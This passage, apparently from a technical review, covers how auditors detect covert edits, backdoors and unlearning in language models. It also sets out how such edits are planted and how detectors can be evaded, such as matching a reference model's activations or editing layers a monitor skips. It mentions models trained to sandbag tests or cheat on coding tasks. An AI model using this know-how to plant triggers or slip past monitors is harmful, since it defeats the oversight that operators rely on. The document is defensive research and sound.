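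An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each fine-tune, across 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. With these results and five test prompts, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, whatever the input. In one test, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced each one's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

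The trace fades when the training data are more varied. Once web text made up half of the data, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic without details. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Researchers usually make their test models by narrow fine-tuning, so much of the evidence on auditing may come from models that are unrealistically easy to read.

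Minder and colleagues did not test their method on direct weight edits. It should work on an edit that removes a refusal direction, since the average difference would point largely along $r$. It should find nothing in a Lazarus edit, which leaves the middle layer's activations unchanged on any text, even text that contains the trigger.

A more detailed comparison breaks the activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

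$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature. On any one input, most of the strengths $f_j(x)$ are zero. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models, in which each feature has one shared strength but a separate direction vector for each model. If a feature's direction vector is large in the suspect model and close to zero in the trusted copy, the feature may represent something that the edit added.

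Crosscoders can also wrongly label features as unique to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version. A crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty, which discourages large feature strengths, labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most were not. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features instead of penalising them all, mostly found genuine ones. An auditor using the L1 version could waste a lot of time on differences that don't exist.

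Neither tool can learn a feature for a trigger that is absent from its training data. Rare examples are also a problem. *Watch the Weights* cites a test of how well sparse autoencoders detect a given concept. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.70 when half of the examples contained the concept and 0.24 when 1% did.

### Signs that a model has unlearned something

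Unlearning seems to leave a detectable trace. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from unmodified ones, using either the text of their answers or their activations. Accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to identify.

Chen and colleagues studied RMU, the method that retrains three neighbouring layers, and NPO, another common method. They found the activations just before the final output especially informative. However, when they projected Yi-34B's activations onto their leading singular vectors, RMU's shift on unrelated prompts appeared in layer 13 but was not clear in the final layer. An auditor who records only the last layer may therefore miss it.

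A classifier trained on one model unlearned with RMU also worked on others, which matters because an auditor rarely has labelled examples from the suspect model. A positive result is useful only if the supplier has not announced the unlearning, because it then indicates that somebody changed the model without telling the customer. The classifier would not show whether the same training run also added a hidden behaviour.

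Outsiders may also be able to infer what a model was made to forget, even when they can't retrieve the knowledge, as Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. Chen and colleagues likewise found that statistics of a model's output can indicate whether a text belongs to the material it was meant to forget. An auditor could compare such findings with the supplier's declared list of topics.

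### Catching a backdoor in use

The early hope for detecting backdoors was a linear probe, which consists of a direction $p$ and a threshold. The probe raises an alarm whenever $p \cdot h$ exceeds the threshold, where $h$ is the residual stream activation. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple probes could catch sleeper agents. They obtained the direction by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for a contrasting sentence, so they needed no examples of the trigger.

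Such probes don't work on every backdoor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan built two for a model with a trigger that switches off refusal, one of them using the contrast between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. The probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they could not cleanly tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whereas a direction taken from the weight difference could.

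Their method, WeightWatch, therefore starts by subtracting the trusted copy. In each layer, it takes the 20 strongest singular directions $u_i$ on the output side of the weight difference, for both the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix. While the model serves users, the method calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction,

$$c_i = \frac{h \cdot u_i}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

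and keeps a record of the lowest and highest values so far. It flags any input with a value outside that range.

The false alarm rate falls as the method sees more traffic. If $n$ ordinary inputs come from the same source, the newest one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 2,320 ranges, because the method skips the last three layers and treats the user's tokens and the model's tokens separately. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10%. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates of around 1% or lower, probably because an unusual input tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

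The rates in the table are percentages of prompts, whereas most other rates in the literature on tampered models are percentages of models. All the backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests.

| Training that planted the backdoor | Trigger | Checkpoints | Triggered prompts flagged before the reply | Triggered prompts flagged by the end of the reply | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
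| LoRA | Four different kinds | 4 | 97% to 100% | 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 1 | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 5 | 82% | 99% | 1.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 15 | 38% | 56% | 1.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 15 | 47% | 73% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Results varied widely around the averages. For the two-word trigger, the share flagged by the end of the reply ranged from 8% to 100% across checkpoints, some of which came from early in training, before the backdoor worked properly. Among the nine later checkpoints, the average was 72%, but the lowest was only 17%. An operator with one model to protect couldn't tell in advance which of these rates would apply to it.

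The direction of the change matters more than its size. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging the prompts on which the two models' activations differed most, whatever the direction. At a false alarm rate of about 2%, this caught at least 96% of triggered prompts in two of the five models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 12%, 20% and 52% in the other three. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without the trigger. The same training had changed how the models handled harmful requests in general, and a single measure of size can't separate that change from the backdoor.

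If the trigger is already in the calibration traffic used to set the ranges, the method will treat it as normal. The researchers blamed common trigger words for the 67% result in the table. Repeating the experiment with rarer words raised the share flagged before the reply from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%, so common words explain only part of the problem. The ranges also widen after every alarm to include the new value. Someone therefore has to investigate the first alarm, because the next use of the same trigger may not cause one.

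For the same reason, WeightWatch is better at catching a backdoor in use than at inspecting a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three popular open models on a million conversations and read the ones that produced the most extreme activations. They found signs of heavy fine-tuning on marketing strategy and image-generation prompts, and confirmed both in the public training data of one model, OLMo. But this kind of search can't find a backdoor unless one of the conversations contains its trigger.

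The method can also recognise questions about topics that a model has unlearned. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful conversations in a model trained to answer them with nonsense. In an RMU model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36% of conversations about those topics. False alarm rates were at most 1.8%.

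In the RMU model, the directions helped cause the forgetting. When the researchers suppressed the flagged ones, accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. This required a setting that flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. At the normal setting, accuracy rose only to 39.7%.

WeightWatch needs a trusted copy, and its tests involved only fine-tuned models. As described, it would miss the Lazarus edit, which changes weights only within the last three layers, because WeightWatch skips those layers. It might also struggle with SteerEdit, which moves activations towards those of a request that the model is willing to answer, so a triggered prompt could easily stay within the normal range along that direction.

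An operator with a trusted copy could adapt the idea to rewritten neurons. The operator could compare the weights to find which neurons have changed, then raise an alarm when a changed neuron that is normally inactive becomes strongly active. In the earlier example, the signal would jump from −0.0005 to 10. This method would be most useful after an authorised update that changed many neurons, when the auditor can't tell from the weights which changes are suspicious. It still needs testing on real edits.

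### When the reference is only a relative

An auditor without an exact trusted copy may still have a related public model. The two models' activations differ on every input, so subtracting them directly would bury a small edit. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce this problem by training the public model to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts. If $\theta$ stands for the public model's weights, training minimises

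$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\bigl\lVert h_l^{\text{public}}(x;\theta) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

over all layers $l$ and roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. They call this activation-matched fine-tuning. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree.

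The disagreement also appears on prompts that resemble the trigger. For the backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts would have set off the payload. The ranking would have given a very good clue to an auditor who had no idea what to look for.

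The researchers scored the rankings with nDCG, which equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first and falls the further down they appear. The last column of the table shows how far the real trigger lies from ordinary prompts, in standard deviations of the ordinary prompts. The auditor would not normally have this number, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger.

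| Hidden behaviour | Models | Ranking score | Score of a random order | Distance of the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors that the team trained | 4 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 7 to 204 |
| Backdoors from other researchers | 4 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 15 to 205 |
| Deliberately poor test results | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 and 5.0 |

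The perfect score for cheating is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and the suspect had been trained almost entirely on tasks of that kind. The two models would probably have disagreed on those tasks anyway. A similar problem affects two of the backdoors from other researchers. The public model was not the suspect's direct ancestor, and separately trained chat models usually handle harmful requests differently. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that separate training can't fully explain the result, but they have no formal way to distinguish its effect from the backdoor's.

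An auditor also can't tell from a ranking whether a model has a backdoor. Every model has a top-ranked group, and the top 5% always contains 26 of the 518 groups. The study reports no false alarm rate for clean models, so an auditor has to treat the top groups as candidates for investigation.

The researchers also trained models to avoid detection by keeping their activations close to the public model's. The Harry Potter backdoor, which had worked every time, then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place. This suggests that hiding from the method makes a backdoor less reliable, but the test covered only one backdoor and one way of hiding.

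The prospects are worse for small direct edits. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects that the auditor might come across by chance, as the researchers acknowledge. The score also adds up disagreement over all layers, but a Lazarus edit changes only the last one, so the remaining mismatch in the other layers could hide the edit. An auditor with the exact base model wouldn't need to train anything, because the other layers would agree perfectly.

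### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Once an auditor has a suspected trigger, sparse autoencoders can help show how the model processes it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers built in a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French, and another phrase makes it switch to German.

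The team trained autoencoders on versions of the model with one and eight billion weights and looked for features that became active on the trigger. A feature that responds to the trigger phrase might also respond to French or to translation in general, so they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with samples of the models' training text. They then tested whether the best features controlled the behaviour by switching them off on triggered prompts and on in clean ones.

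Features that detected the trigger often had little or no control over the language switch. In layer 15 of the larger model, some features in the attention and feed-forward outputs identified the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. Switching on such a feature made at most 2% of clean prompts continue in French. For one perfect detector in the attention output, switching off the selected features didn't reduce the language switch.

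Features in the residual stream gave much more control. In the best French case, switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and switching one on made 89% of clean prompts continue in French. For German, switching features off cut the share from 92% to zero, but switching them on had almost no effect. The models' training data contained very little German, which may be why one feature wasn't enough to produce it.

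By the last layer, the best French feature mainly reflected that the model was about to write French. It activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were in response to the trigger. Turning off the selected features at that layer did not stop the model from switching to French.

An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a suspicious phrase can use it as an alarm, but removing the feature may not remove the backdoor. Khilar found the same with the weights that revealed a trigger. The Lazarus edit should be simpler to remove, because switching off its rewritten neurons removes all of it.

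Antoun and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know it. In layer 15, these autoencoders still contained features that detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to pick out those features from the tens of thousands in each autoencoder. A real auditor wouldn't have such prompts, so the results don't show that autoencoders can find an unknown trigger.

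### Telling edited facts from learned ones

Researchers have built dedicated activation tests for only one kind of direct edit, the fact edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier to tell whether an answer comes from a model's original training or from a later edit. For each question, the classifier receives the last layer's activations and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It learns from just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

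The researchers tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which works similarly to MEND. In a harder test, the classifier had to judge a fine-tuned version of the model with edits from a different dataset. The table gives F1 scores; guessing would score about 50%.

| Editing method | Same model and dataset | Fine-tuned version and different dataset |
|---|---|---|
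| ROME | 91% to 98% | 83% to 91% |
| MEMIT | 74% to 89% | 70% to 77% |
| MALMEN | 62% to 76% | 7% to 64% |
| MEND | 54% to 81% | not tested |

ROME edits are easy to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. MALMEN edits leave the probabilities close to those of unedited facts, and a classifier trained to detect them on one dataset may not work on another.

In all these tests, the classifier was trained and tested on edits made with the same method. The researchers did not test whether a classifier trained on one method, such as ROME, would recognise edits made with an unknown method, and left that to future work. The differences between the methods suggest that it often wouldn't. An auditor could train on several methods at once, but an attacker might use a different one.

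Identifying the purpose of an edit is even harder. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) tests classifiers on five kinds of malicious edit and one harmless kind. The classifiers did reasonably well and worked to some extent on unfamiliar data, but the researchers do not yet consider them accurate.

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *EditRisk-Bench* that malicious fact edits are difficult to detect because the model keeps most of its general abilities. Their results only partly support this. Across three models with seven or eight billion weights, ROME edits scored only 41% to 50% on their measure of how well a model's other knowledge survives. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model might notice side effects that large by asking both models the same questions.

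False alarms are a serious problem when the auditor has many facts to check. In the best case for ROME, the classifier caught 97.4% of edited facts, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged really were edited. Half of the test facts were edited, so these figures imply a false alarm rate of

$$0.974 \times \frac{1 - 0.986}{0.986} \approx 1.4\%.$$

If an auditor checked 10,000 facts and only one had been edited, the classifier would wrongly flag about 140 others. The auditor would then have to look into each flagged fact, and would find the edit only if the altered fact was among the 10,000 checked.

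## Deciding what an audit result proves

False alarms cause the same trouble when an auditor screens whole models instead of single facts. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 checkpoints, and 1 in 100 contains a covert edit. The hub uses the five-feature detector from Zeng and colleagues, which needs no trusted copy and had a detection rate of 91.4% and a false alarm rate of 9.7% in their test. On average, the scan would give these results:

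| | Altered models | Unaltered models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 960 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 8,940 |

Only 91 of the 1,051 flagged models, about 9%, contain an edit. If only 1 in 1,000 models contains an edit, the detector flags 9 edited models and 969 unedited ones, so about 1% of the flagged models contain an edit.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. The odds that a model is altered are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't. A flag changes them as follows:

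$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.914}{0.097} \approx 9.4 \times \text{odds before}.$$

When a model passes, the multiplier is $(1-0.914)/(1-0.097) \approx 0.095$, so the odds fall to about a tenth of what they were.

| Probability of an edit before the scan | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
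| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1 in 95 |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 1 in 11 |

Nobody knows what share of public checkpoints contain covert edits, so the starting probability for a random download is a guess. An auditor sometimes has better information, such as logs that show an unexplained write to the checkpoint. The starting probability might then be closer to 1 in 2, and a flag would be strong evidence of tampering.

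The false alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 31 clean models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 25%, so the 9% in the table could be as high as 24% or as low as 4%. When edits are rare, a low false alarm rate matters more than a high detection rate. GPT-6 Astra, the better of the two LLM auditors in the same study, caught only 72.8% of the edits but wrongly flagged just one of 103 clean models. At those rates, if 1 in 100 models is altered, a flag is right 43% of the time. But one false alarm in 103 is consistent with a true rate of up to 5.3%, which would lower the 43% to 12%.

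### Adding a second test

If the auditor runs a second test with the same two rates on every flagged model, and the errors of the two tests are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds by 9.4 again. With 1 in 100 models altered, the probability of an edit rises from 9% to 47%. Requiring both flags misses more edits, because both tests catch an altered model only 84% of the time ($0.914^2$). Investigating every model that either test flags would catch 99% of the edits but raise false alarms on 18% of the clean models.

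Independence between the two tests is a strong assumption. The probability depends on how often the second test also flags clean models that the first wrongly flagged. If it flags half of them instead of 9.7%, two flags give a probability of only 15%. If it flags all of them, the second flag adds no evidence.

Tests that measure the same neurons are likely to fail on the same models. For example, a clean model in which one neuron has unusually long vectors could trigger both length-based features in the detector by Zeng and colleagues. Using both features caught two more edited models than rank agreement alone but left the number of false alarms unchanged.

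The other three features share a different weakness because they all describe the neuron with the longest writing vector. If the edit is in another neuron, all three describe the wrong one. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three tests whose targets are chosen separately.

Errors can also be correlated across tests that use the same models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar ran four series of tests against attackers who tried to hide the trace, each on the same eight backdoored models. In every series, the method found the trigger in six models and missed the same two. If the misses had been independent, the chance of all four series missing the same pair would have been about one in 22,000. Khilar recommends treating the four series as a single result with a 25% miss rate.

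A second test is better if it uses different evidence from the first. After a weight scan flags a neuron, the auditor can read off the tokens it promotes, switch it off, and check whether any change in behaviour matches the suspected payload. If the auditor finds a trigger that reliably makes the model issue a harmful command, the base rate hardly matters, because the auditor has observed the danger directly. This doesn't prove that somebody planted the trigger, since models also respond to unintended ones.

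### What a clean result means

A pass from the detector lowers the odds of an edit by a factor of about ten only if the edit is of the kind the detector was tested on. Suppose half of all altered models contain some other kind of edit, which the detector flags no more often than it flags clean models. The overall detection rate drops to about 51%, and a pass lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.8. If 1 in 100 models is altered, a model that passes has a 1 in 180 chance of containing an edit, instead of 1 in 1,040, and running the same detector again wouldn't lower that chance.

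The same arithmetic applies to an undetermined verdict. Based on Zeng and colleagues' results, an undetermined verdict from GPT-6 Astra multiplies the odds of an edit by 0.27, and a "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 multiplies them by 0.44. If the auditor thought an edit as likely as not beforehand, the probability would fall to 22% after Astra's verdict or 31% after Opus's. Both are too high to justify giving the model access to a company's servers.

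### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests can reduce misses, but only up to a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, even to an auditor who can read every weight. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

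"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, each chosen at random by its own training procedure. A test $A$ receives the full description of one of them and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

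The left-hand side is the test's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. For the five-feature detector on Lazarus edits, this gap is 82 percentage points. For an undetectable backdoor, it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem size grows. The definition covers every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial, including tests nobody has invented yet.

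The proof applies to a narrow class of networks with one hidden layer. In the main version, the network computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Training changes only the output weights $w_i$, while the random vectors $g_i$ stay fixed. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern along a secret direction that serves as the key.

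Telling these numbers from honestly generated random ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points in the grid. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible in high dimensions, even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. A second version of the theorem, for networks with the more common ReLU function, assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. This is the task of detecting a faint signal that involves only a few unknown coordinates.

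Lattice problems also underlie several of the post-quantum standards. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 don't affect those standards, and the companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's separate papers on lattice cryptography. So the announcement is no reason to doubt the theorem's assumption, though the theorem would no longer apply if someone found a fast algorithm for these problems.

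Goldwasser and colleagues describe another construction that works on any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, determines the output. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find a single input on which the original and altered models differ, even with access to the altered model's weights. The researchers did not try to hide the signature check itself, so an auditor who reads the weights might well notice it. Even then, the auditor would have no feasible way to find an input that passes the check by running the model.

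### Extensions to larger networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their attack changes some weights in the final, fully connected layers by adding random noise and a weak signal along a hidden direction. They compare the result with a model that received only the noise. This second model is harmless if the original model's predictions have enough margin, because the noise alone then almost never changes them.

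After subtracting the original weights and rescaling, the auditor has to decide which of two distributions the changes came from:

$$\mathcal{N}(0,I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal{N}(0,\,I+\theta\,ss^\top).$$

Here $s$ is the hidden direction, which has only a few non-zero entries, and $\theta$ is the signal strength relative to the noise. This is the sparse PCA problem again. A trusted copy gives no further help, because the auditor has already subtracted the original weights. The auditor can see that the weights have changed but can't efficiently tell whether the change is harmless.

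That conclusion depends on which models the auditor will accept. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should pass any model that behaves harmlessly, including one with pointless noise in its weights. An auditor who rejects every unexplained change doesn't have to meet that standard. If a supplier claims to have fine-tuned a model but the weight changes look like random noise in a few columns, the auditor can reject the model without solving sparse PCA.

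The guarantee also concerns networks as they grow without limit, so it may not hold for networks as small as those in the experiments. On ResNet-18 with images of house numbers, the attack lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2% on average, while noise alone left it at 94.3%. An accuracy test would often distinguish the attacked network from one with only noise added. For a vision transformer on a different set of images, accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with detection rates averaging 12 percentage points above their false alarm rates.

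Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
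- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The honest and backdoored models then come from nearly the same distribution. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most $\sqrt{m/n}$. For a first layer that compresses $n = 10{,}000$ inputs into $m = 100$ numbers, the limit is about 10 percentage points.

Unlike the others, this backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that produces almost the same output, for instance to make a system confuse two images. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding such a pair without the owner's key is infeasible. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one by exhaustive search, but that wouldn't prove tampering, because honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too.

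Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, using a cryptographic technique that makes a program's inner workings unintelligible. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this technique is still far too slow to be practical. The proof for language models also requires even the "honest" models to contain scrambled programs, which no ordinary language model does.

### Triggers that a model learns from examples

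The theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the randomness behind them. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only mislabel training data, and proves that if this attacker plants a rule for recognising triggers, some defender could reconstruct it.

The proof starts from the fact that an attacker who plants a backdoor through training must teach the model the trigger rule. If training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same training with the same result. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

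Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large. The attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The other rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, in a form that is very hard to learn. Under that rule, the models and the reconstructions were both about 50% accurate, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

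A defender's main difficulty is getting the examples. Kaneko searched for triggers in the backdoored model instead of taking examples from the attacker's rule, and reconstruction still worked well for triggers that combined up to eight strings. With ten strings, most attempts had not succeeded after 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

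Kaneko explicitly excludes direct changes to the weights. The Lazarus edit does change weights directly, but it learns its trigger from examples, so a similar argument probably applies to it. That would be little help to an auditor, because the smallest version of the edit used seven sessions that contained the trigger, and an auditor who had those sessions would probably spot the trigger by reading them.

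### Do the theorems apply to a small edit?

These proofs show that undetectable backdoors exist in some kinds of network. They don't show that a ROME, SteerEdit or Lazarus edit to an ordinary language model is undetectable, and tests have detected many Lazarus edits. For other networks, the proofs are still a reason to doubt anyone who offers to certify from the weights alone that a model has no backdoor. They also limit trigger searches because, as Khilar notes, an auditor can test a candidate trigger, so any method that reliably found triggers would also detect backdoors.

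When somebody edits a finished language model, an unaltered original exists. An auditor with a trusted copy of it can compare the two files and see that they differ, regardless of any assumption about lattices or sparse PCA. This comparison is impossible in the first theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, because the backdoor is in the random numbers from which the network is built, so there is no unaltered original.

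An auditor who finds a change may still be unable to determine what it does. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. An auditor can inspect such a model's weights but may have no efficient way to recover the trigger. The operations would probably take far more than seven neurons, so comparing the model with the original should expose them. The auditor would then have to decide whether to accept a change whose purpose nobody could establish.

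### A trusted copy and no authorised change

The easiest case is when the auditor has a trusted copy of the model. For example, a developer can check whether the deployed model is the one that passed the safety evaluations by comparing its weights exactly with the copy's. This settles the question provided that nobody has tampered with the copy.

If the model's weights differ at all from the trusted copy, the auditor should take the model out of service and restore that copy. The auditor doesn't need to know what the change does first, since nobody authorised it. Base rates matter little, because an exact comparison has practically no false alarms once both copies are in the same format. The altered checkpoint should go to investigators, who can interpret the difference and look for the person responsible.

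The comparison can be inconclusive if the server holds the weights in a form that the auditor can't convert back. Reloading the model from the trusted copy is an easy way to ensure that the server is running the trusted weights. The auditor should first save the weights already on the server, since they may be the only evidence of an edit.

### A trusted copy and an authorised update

After an authorised update, the weights are supposed to differ from the trusted copy, so the auditor has to check whether the update explains the whole difference. If the update is exactly repeatable, as most quantization and merging is, the auditor should repeat it on the trusted copy and require the result to match the updated weights exactly.

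Most fine-tuning and unlearning runs don't repeat exactly. For these, a sensible order is to start with the cheap tests that could rule the update out and leave interpretation for later:

1. Check that only the layers named in the supplier's description have changed.
2. Measure the change to each neuron and the singular values, and compare them with those of several innocent updates of the same kind.
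3. Project the outliers onto the vocabulary, and look for words or commands that the brief doesn't explain.
4. Run both models on the tasks the update was for and on unrelated ones, and compare the probabilities they give to each token as well as the final answers.
5. Switch off or restore any suspicious neurons, and see what changes.

An outlier at step 2 justifies continuing the audit, but it isn't enough to accuse the supplier. Most updates are presumably honest, so most outliers will have an innocent cause. The supplier may be able to explain an outlier by providing intermediate checkpoints or the training data.

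If the verdict is still undetermined, the organisation should keep using the previous version. Waiting usually does little harm compared with the damage an edited agent could do, unless the update fixes something urgent. The organisation can also carry out the update itself, starting from the trusted copy, because controlling its own training run is easier than working out what someone else's weights do. This doesn't protect against poisoned training data, so the organisation needs to check the data too.

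### No trusted copy

If an auditor has no copy of the base model, the first step is to try to get one. A supplier who can't or won't name the base model gives the buyer a good reason to choose another product. If the base model is public, the auditor can treat the supplied model as an authorised update to it. A closely related model is less useful, but it still allows some activation comparisons.

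Without a reference to compare against, the auditor should combine different kinds of tests. A scan of the last feed-forward block can find rewritten neurons, a trigger search can find some backdoors introduced by training, and an LLM auditor can pursue leads that neither test was designed for. The auditor should first run each test on known edited and known clean models of the same type, so that the measured error rates are relevant to the suspect model. It is also safest to run the suspect model on an isolated machine without network access.

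Strong, reproducible evidence of a harmful trigger is enough to reject the model. A statistical flag alone is reason to investigate further or choose a different model. If the tests find nothing, the verdict is undetermined, and the audit report should list the kinds of edit each test covers and its detection rate for each. A buyer who sees only "passed" would not know that nobody had tried the tests on some kinds of edit, such as SteerEdit. Zeng and colleagues want hubs to show a model's provenance and audit status before download, and to warn users that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

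Whether an undetermined model is acceptable depends on its use. A company might reasonably use one to summarise public documents for a person who reads the summaries. An agent that can change production systems ought to run on a model with a known history.

### Reducing the harm of a missed edit

Every one of these procedures can miss an edit, so the damage a missed edit could do matters as much as the audit result. A rough estimate of the expected loss is

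$$P(\text{edited}) \times P(\text{payload runs}\mid\text{edited}) \times \text{damage}.$$

Suppose that after an audit, there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model contains a covert edit, the payload would run half the time, and an agent with production credentials could cause $20 million of damage. The expected loss is $10,000. If the company gives the agent no credentials and only a disposable copy of the data, so that the worst damage is $50,000, the expected loss falls to $25. Limiting permissions this way reduces the expected loss by a factor of 400, compared with a factor of ten for another clean scan under the most favourable assumptions, and it also works against edits that no scan can detect.

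In two widely used agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, agents can use a command line, the network and credentials by default. One successful command could therefore give an attacker roughly the same control as logging in as the user. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them.

Network limits are especially useful against short payloads, which usually have to download a longer program. If the agent can connect only to approved addresses, the download fails. A command that deletes files needs no network, so the agent should also have write access only to the files for its current task, and there should be backups that it can't change.

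Zeng and colleagues also recommend that a person approve generated commands, file changes and transfers of data outside the organisation. Approval works best when it is rare, because someone who has to confirm hundreds of routine commands a day will probably stop reading them. A command that downloads and runs a script also looks much like an ordinary software installation. It makes more sense to block the most dangerous actions automatically and require approval only for the few that are both risky and necessary.

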